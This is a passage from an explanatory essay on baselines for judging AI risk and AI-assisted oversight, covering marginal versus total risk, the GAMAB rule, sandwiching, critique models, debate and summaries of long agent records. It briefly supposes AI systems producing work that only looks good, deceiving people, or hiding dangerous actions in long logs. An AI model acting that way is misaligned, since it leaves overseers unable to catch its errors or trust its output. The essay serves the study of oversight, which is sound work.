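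Counting only marginal risk can also leave much of the total risk unassigned to any company. Suppose that each of three companies independently has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a second catastrophe would make no difference after the first. The total risk is 87.5%. If any one company stopped, the total would fall to 75%, so each company's marginal risk is 12.5 points. The three marginal risks add up to 37.5 points, leaving 50 points unassigned. If each company had a 1% chance instead, the marginal risks would add up to 2.94 points out of a total of 2.97. Marginal accounting therefore works well only when the total risk is small.

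Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause his cancer. Each mine's operator could truthfully argue that he would have developed cancer even without the exposure at that mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five operators liable.

Defenders of marginal reasoning can reply that using it doesn't mean accepting the total risk. Anthropic's policy requires the company to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its contribution is limited. This is better than reporting only marginal risk, because it gives governments and the public information they can act on. But the policy sets no level of total risk at which Anthropic must stop if careless rivals are keeping up.

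They can also reply that a company can't control what others do, so it should take their behaviour as given. This is less convincing because companies respond to one another. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies take into account the models they expect competitors to release, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A release can also change the baseline, since rivals may treat the new model as a reason to weaken their own safeguards. The world without the release would then have stronger safeguards at rival companies as well as one fewer model.

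The two sides largely agree that the remedy should come from outside the companies. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable, and Anthropic writes that its industry-wide recommendations would best be carried out through outside governance of all the relevant developers. Until such governance exists, a company that reports its model's risk against both baselines at least lets readers see whether the small increases in risk are adding up.

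### The European transport rule

European transport regulation includes a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Like a competitor clause, GAMAB compares a system with what already exists, but the two can use different baselines. If three railways have 1, 2 and 10 serious accidents per billion kilometres, GAMAB would compare a new railway with the better systems, while a competitor clause would let the safer railways use the one with 10 as their baseline. GAMAB also becomes stricter as technology improves.

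The Frontier Model Forum mentions a similar idea for AI, in which developers would commit to safety standards at least as strict as those already common in the industry and share enough information for others to do the same. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' protections is similar, but it applies only if all the relevant competitors are careful.

The rule fits trains better than chatbots because a new signalling system normally replaces the old one, so the risk falls if the new system is safer. A new AI model is usually added to the models already in use, and nobody can recall one that people have downloaded, so the total risk can rise even if each new model is as safe as the last. To keep risk from accumulating, the rule would have to apply to the total risk after the release. Even the first 5% increase in the table would then break the rule.

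Some AI systems do replace an existing process, such as a manual check of applications. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue for comparing such a system with the process it replaces, because the right answers needed to measure the absolute risk of either are often unavailable. They also point out that people may consider a long-standing process safe only by convention. If the old process was dangerous, an AI could meet a standard of "at least as good" and the danger would continue.

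## What should AI help for human overseers be compared with?

People also use AI to help them check the work of other AI systems. AI companies pay people to rate a chatbot's answers, then train the chatbot to give answers that raters would score highly. Engineers review code that an AI wrote. As the answers get longer and the code more complicated, reviewers miss more mistakes, and training can then reward work that only looks good. Oversight assistance is AI help for these reviewers, such as pointing out possible errors, collecting evidence or summarising a long record. It is part of scalable oversight, the wider problem of how to supervise AI systems that may be better at a task than their supervisors.

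A reviewer with an AI assistant is in much the same position as a doctor with an AI advisor, so the same baselines apply: the reviewer alone, a second reviewer, the AI alone and the raw record. But the assistant may be the same model as the one under review, or a closely related one, and may then miss mistakes that it would make itself.

### Sandwiching

Researchers need to know the right answers to test whether assistance works, but oversight is hardest when nobody knows them. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only mark the results at the end. The non-experts stand in for people who will one day supervise models that outperform every expert.

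*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a simplified version that used questions with known answers instead of expert markers. Some were exam questions from many subjects. Others were about a story of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes to answer each one. The assistant was a chatbot that often made mistakes.

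| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Weighted vote of four people | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, simplest prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

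On the exam questions, one person with the model scored 18.2 points higher than one person alone, but only 9.4 points higher than a vote of four unaided people. On the story questions, voting barely helped because none of the four had time to read the story. Assisted people also scored about 10 points higher than the model alone on both tasks, which counts as synergy.

Sandwiching studies usually measure success by how close the non-experts get to the experts. On the exam questions, the model closed 55% of the gap between one unaided person's score and the estimated expert score. That estimate is a guess at what a committee of specialists would score. On the story questions, the "experts" were people who had time to read the story.

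The unaided baseline also depends on which participants are counted. Each task started with five, but Bowman and colleagues dropped the best participant from each because those two beat the model, scoring 84% and 89% without help. This makes sense because sandwiching requires people who are worse than the model, but including them would have raised the unaided averages to about 62.6% and 56.7%. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that dropping them made it harder to observe cases where the model doesn't help. The unaided participants also couldn't search the web, which most people would do if they had no chatbot.

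Suitable tasks have become harder to find as models improve. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) considered more than forty sets of test questions for a later study, and most often rejected a set because models already scored close to the maximum. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the sandwich design to a more open-ended task, in which people who can't check code try to get a model to plan the software they want. The study evaluates the plan rather than the finished program, partly because reviewing a large program takes a lot of expertise.

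### Criticism written by a model

Two OpenAI studies tested assistants that point out flaws. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) asked reviewers to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of a text. In one condition, the reviewers also saw up to eight criticisms written by a model. To create a reference standard, the researchers had other people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Reviewers found this flaw 45% of the time with the model's criticisms and 27% without them. They had no time limit and took about equally long in both conditions, so extra time probably doesn't explain the gain.

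A second reviewer might have helped as much as the model. If two people each find 27% of the flaws and miss flaws independently, together they will find 46.7% on average (1 − 0.73²), about as many as one person with the model. A real pair would do somewhat worse, because people's mistakes overlap, and would take twice as much working time. The experiment also didn't score the AI alone, and most of the flaws that assisted reviewers reported came directly from the model's list, so we can't tell how much the reviewers themselves added.

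*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared AI-assisted code reviewers with both unassisted reviewers and the AI alone. The AI was CriticGPT, a model the researchers trained to criticise code. The reviewers were paid, had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked without it. The assisted reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints.

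Thoroughness alone is a poor basis for comparison, because a critic that lists more problems will find more real bugs but make more false claims. McAleese and colleagues therefore tested versions of CriticGPT that wrote shorter or longer lists. People working with CriticGPT achieved a better combination of thoroughness and accuracy than any of the models alone.

The study also compared CriticGPT with a second human reviewer, but the two results are hard to compare. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that one person had already rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person who read its criticism agreed in 24% of cases that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without any criticism, they gave a similarly poor rating in 6% of cases. But the 24% covers only the answers that CriticGPT criticised, while the 6% covers "flawless"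 answers in general. If CriticGPT criticised a quarter of the answers, both methods would find the same number of bad ones (24% of 25% is 6%). If it criticised half, it would find twice as many as a second person working without it.

### Debate and its baselines

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested this with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could read and quote the stories, and software confirmed which quotes were genuine. The paper mainly compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer while the judge questions it. The researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

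| What the judge had | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 60% | 48% |
| A consultant | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |
| The story itself | 89% or more (estimate) | 92.5% |

Human judges who read debates scored 28 points higher than those who saw only the question, but only 10 points higher than those given consultancy. The first comparison shows mainly that people answer better when they have some information about the story. In the last row, which gives the result for the raw record, an AI that could read the story scored higher than people who read debates about it. Debate therefore makes sense here only if people can't trust an AI's answer and can't read the story themselves.

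Consultancy is a weak baseline if the AI is usually right. Suppose a judge agrees with a correct consultant 90% of the time and rejects an incorrect one 60% of the time.

| How the consultant gets its answer (all figures invented) | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Researchers assign it, and it is right half the time | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75% |
| The AI chooses it, and it is right 90% of the time | 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87% |

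If the same judge scored 85% with debates, debate would be 10 points better than the first kind of consultancy and 2 points worse than the second.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate and consultancy with weaker AI models as the judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat consultancy when the AI was assigned an answer to defend, but whether it beat a judge answering without help depended on the task. When the AI could choose which answer to defend, judges accepted its choice less often in a debate than in a consultancy, so training on their decisions would be less likely to reinforce the AI's mistakes.

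The better consultancy baseline depends on the AI that people expect to supervise. A consultant assigned a wrong answer imitates an AI that is trying to mislead, while a consultant that picks its own answer is the natural comparison for a chatbot that usually tries to be right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a kind of consultancy, which makes consultancy the closest thing to usual care.

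In Khan and colleagues' tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Debate's lead over consultancy therefore grows as the AI gets stronger, partly because the baseline gets worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes another baseline, double consultancy, in which the judge hears a separate consultant for each answer. It was the strongest baseline in the study that introduced it. Comparing debate with double consultancy shows how much judges gain from letting the two sides answer each other, beyond hearing both.

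### Newer studies of human raters

All of these experiments used models that are now old. For newer models, Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), sets the demanding standard that well-designed assistance should let people and AI together outperform either alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, most of whom worked at the same company, tested this on fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Raters judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, as did an AI with a search engine.

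| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with a human vote on the 280 cases where it was least confident | 89.3% |
| The same, but the people also saw the AI's search results and evidence | 91.3% |

The fourth row beats AI alone because people did better than the AI on the 280 uncertain cases, where their vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. To find the best kind of assistance for these cases, the researchers showed nine groups different parts of the AI's output and gave a tenth group no help. Individuals without help were right 69.3% of the time. Only showing search results and quoted evidence alone made a significant difference, raising accuracy to 73.3%. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did much better where the AI was right but significantly worse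 where it was wrong.

The final step from 89.3% to 91.3% is less certain, because the assisted ratings came from a later round than the unaided ones, after some raters had practised. The assisted raters also worked more slowly, at 14.8 ratings per hour compared with 25.2 in the first round, though their cases were harder. In a still later round, unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%, and combining their votes with the AI gave 90.3%. The number of votes per sentence varied between rounds, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but practice may explain a good part of the 2-point gain. By that last round, seeing the evidence no longer helped raters, and seeing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate.

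Rishub Jain, one of that study's two lead researchers, also led two tests on a wider range of tasks. The first, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found that GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer from unaided people 49.9% of the time. The best method of choosing between the two was right 69.3% of the time, a gain over the AI alone far too small for the study to detect reliably. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor predictor of which ones.

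Xu and colleagues also tried having the assistant break each question into smaller ones and pass the hardest to people. This helped with some factual questions but not with spotting deception. Given a conversation in which an AI might be deceiving someone about gardening, the assistant produced questions about gardening but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

In the second test, published by Shi and colleagues in October 2026, 416 people judged 3,957 items, including lies told by AI and unsafe plans for AI agents. Committees of three unaided people were right 62.5% of the time. Committees were right 61.7% of the time when given three suggested answers from Claude Sonnet, and 64.5% of the time when Gemini divided up the task. Sonnet alone was right 65.3% of the time.

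Shi and colleagues also describe two mistakes they caught in their own baseline. On one set of questions, the unaided committees had about seven members because of leftover data, while the assisted ones had about three. Larger committees usually vote more accurately, and this difference had reversed the apparent effect of the assistance. On another set, their software discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format. It discarded only 0.08% of the answers from one of the assisted groups, whose screen controlled the format.

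This table shows which comparisons each study with human reviewers included.

| Study | AI alone | More than one unaided person | Equal time | Raw record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Yes | Vote of four | Yes, on the stories | Yes |
| Saunders and colleagues | No | No | No limit, but about equal | Yes |
| McAleese and colleagues | Yes | Second rater, in a separate test | Not fixed | Yes, and reviewers could run the code |
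| Khan and colleagues | Only as an AI judge with the story | No | Equal limits on transcript length | Only as a published estimate |
| Jain and colleagues | Yes | Majority vote | Not fixed | Yes, through their own web searches |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | Majority vote | Not fixed | Yes |
| Shi and colleagues | Yes | Vote of three | Not fixed | Yes |

The AI alone is now a standard comparator, but studies don't routinely give people the same amount of time with and without assistance. Equal time matters because assistance gives people more to read. Shi and colleagues found that some raters took much longer with assistance without consistently becoming more accurate.

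### A thousand code changes

In this invented example, a software company tests four ways to review 1,000 code changes, 50 of which contain a flaw.

| Who reviews (all figures invented) | Flaws caught | False alarms | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30 | 76 | 1,000 |
| Two independent reviewers, either of whom may flag a change | 42 | 146 | 2,000 |
| AI alone | 40 | 95 | 0 |
| One reviewer with AI | 43 | 95 | 1,000 |

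One reviewer catches 60% of the flaws and wrongly flags 8% of the 950 sound changes. Two such reviewers both miss a flaw 16% of the time (0.4²), so together they catch 84%, or 42 of the 50 flaws. They both clear a sound change 84.6% of the time (0.92²), so together they raise 146 false alarms.

The assisted reviewer catches 13 more flaws than one unassisted reviewer but raises 19 more false alarms. Compared with two unassisted reviewers, the assisted reviewer catches one more flaw and raises 51 fewer false alarms, with half the work. But the assisted reviewer catches only three more flaws than the AI alone, with the same number of false alarms. If each review takes ten minutes, the company pays for 167 hours of work to catch those three flaws, or about 56 hours per flaw. The test included only 50 flaws, so even that difference could be due to chance, and the company might be tempted to let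 the AI review the code by itself.

Now suppose 10 of the 50 flaws are of a kind the AI always misses, such as a failure to check who is allowed to delete a file.

| Who reviews (all figures invented) | The 10 flaws the AI misses | The other 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Two independent reviewers | About 8 | About 34 | 42 |
| AI alone | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| One reviewer with AI | 3 | 40 | 43 |

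The three flaws that the assisted reviewer adds to the AI's total are all of the kind the AI misses, which is the kind the company needs a human to catch. But the same reviewer would have caught six flaws of this kind without the AI, and perhaps looks less carefully at changes that the AI has cleared. The assistance therefore leads the reviewer to catch 16 more ordinary flaws but three fewer of the kind the AI misses. If a flaw the AI misses does more than about five times as much damage as an ordinary one (16 ÷ 3), the assistance makes the reviews worse overall, even before counting the false alarms.

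The balance also changes as the AI that writes the code improves. Suppose it learns to avoid most of the ordinary flaws but still makes the 10 that the assistant can't detect. The assistant helps the reviewer catch the 40% of ordinary flaws they would otherwise miss. Once there are fewer than about eight ordinary flaws per thousand changes, that gain is smaller than the three flaws lost, and the reviewer catches more without the assistant.

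The company could instead have the reviewer and the AI work separately and investigate every change that either one flags. This would catch 46 flaws, 40 from the AI and six more from the reviewer, with the same 1,000 human reviews. If their false alarms were independent, they would raise about 163 in total, or 68 more than the assisted reviewer. Whether this is better depends on how much work it takes to investigate a false alarm.

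### Do assistants and people miss the same things?

Shi and colleagues' results resemble the code example. On questions that Sonnet alone got wrong, committees were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with Sonnet's suggestions. On questions that the method using Gemini got wrong, its help lowered their accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8%. When the AI was right, Sonnet's help raised the committees' accuracy by 7.3 points and the Gemini method's by 11.5. Overall accuracy therefore hardly changed, but the number of Sonnet's errors that committees could correct fell from 127 to about 71 per thousand questions. People also recognised fewer of the unsafe plans with help. They recognised 89.7% without it, 81.2% with Sonnet and 84.9% with the Gemini method.

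The right answer was often on the screen. In two of the tasks, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but one of its other two suggestions was right, people who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% and 16% of the time, probably because they found the wrong answer more convincing. They weren't simply copying Sonnet's first choice, since they saw the three suggestions in random order and didn't know which one it had ranked first.

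This evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers can't show that help was assigned at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. On two sets of factual questions, the AI-alone score also came from models that could search the web, while the assistants couldn't. Some of the damage may come from poor advice that a better tool would avoid. But Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern among groups tested at the same time. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did worse than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong.

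A second AI is only a partial substitute for a human. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet's errors correlated with Gemini's at 0.60, while people's errors correlated with a model's at 0.41. Someone who always picked the right answer when either source had it would score 74.9% with the two models, but 78.1% to 79.1% with one model and the human committee. The earlier study of AI-made images found the same pattern.

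Sonnet and Gemini come from different companies, and a model that checks its own work would presumably share even more errors with the work it checks, because it may miss the same flaws when checking that it missed when writing. Saunders and colleagues provide some evidence that a model can still find some of its own mistakes. Their critic was the same model that had written some of the summaries, and people found something to criticise in 78% of those summaries with its help, compared with 54% without it. However, they also found signs that models can detect that a summary is bad without being able to explain why, so an empty list of criticisms doesn't prove that the work is good.

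A company could measure the problem directly by testing its assistant on work from the model that people will supervise. It would first record which flaws the assistant misses alone, then count how many of those flaws reviewers catch with and without its help. An average over all flaws can hide a large drop in how many of these reviewers catch when they have the assistant's help.

### Summaries and raw records

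An AI agent that works for several hours may leave a record far too long for anyone to read in full. The overseer can then read part of the record or an AI's summary of all of it. Suppose one line, which could be anywhere in the record, reveals that the agent did something dangerous. An overseer who reads that line recognises the danger 90% of the time. The summary mentions the danger 60% of the time.

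| Share of the record the overseer has time to read (all figures invented) | Danger found with the raw record | Danger found with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 54% |
| 50% | 45% | 54% |
| 100% | 90% | 54% |

The summary is six times as good as the record for an overseer in a hurry, but much worse for one who has time to read everything. A study that doesn't limit the reading time, or doesn't report it, can't show which case applies. The result also depends on the summariser. If it tends to miss the same things as the agent and mentions the line only 10% of the time, the summary is no better than reading a tenth of the record.

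The most useful test would give some overseers the record, some the summary and some both, and allow each group the same amount of time. People with both could use the summary to decide which parts of the record to read, though a reassuring summary might also stop them from reading it. Jain and colleagues' study used a compromise between a record and a summary, showing raters a few verbatim quotes with links to the pages they came from. Raters could check the AI's selection without reading everything or relying on its conclusions.

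### When there is no reference standard

In real oversight, nobody has a list of the flaws. Researchers can plant some, as both OpenAI studies did, but planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. McAleese and colleagues asked the people who planted bugs to check that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts, which made the test harder for AI. They also used natural bugs that a human rater had already found, which made that test easier for humans. A comparison between people and AI could therefore give different results on the two sets.

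Another approach is to examine only the cases where the new process and the old one disagree. As in the bail study, cases where two yes-or-no decisions agree can't affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose a company reviews 1,000 code changes with and without an AI assistant, using different reviewers, and the two reviews disagree on 80. Experts study only those 80 and find that the assisted review was right on 55 and the unaided one on 25. The assisted reviews are therefore more accurate by 30 changes, or 3 percentage points across all 1,000.

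This method can't show how many flaws both reviews missed. If 20 of the 920 changes contain a flaw that neither reviewer noticed, the company won't find out. To estimate that number, the experts would also have to check a random sample of the changes on which the reviews agreed.

Chen and colleagues apply a similar comparison to an organisation that has two people score every application for funding or a contract. If their scores differ by more than a set amount, a third person resolves the difference. The organisation wants to replace one of the first two with an AI, but it has no record of which past decisions were right. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the AI and the existing reviewers on things that can be measured without such a record, such as how consistent they are and how often they agree, and saving expert checks for high-stakes disagreements. They warn that agreement may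 mean little if the AI learned from the reviewers' past scores. Consistency is also limited as a measure, because an AI can be consistent while overlooking the same flaw every time.

The most direct test of AI help in training would be to train one model on assisted ratings and another on unaided ratings, then see which behaves better. McAleese and colleagues call this the ideal evaluation but consider it too expensive, so they assume that catching more bugs leads to a better model. They note that this assumption could fail if the AI critic introduces consistent biases of its own, which training would then pass on to the new model. Even the ideal evaluation needs somebody to judge the two trained models, and judges who use the same assistant may miss the same flaws again.
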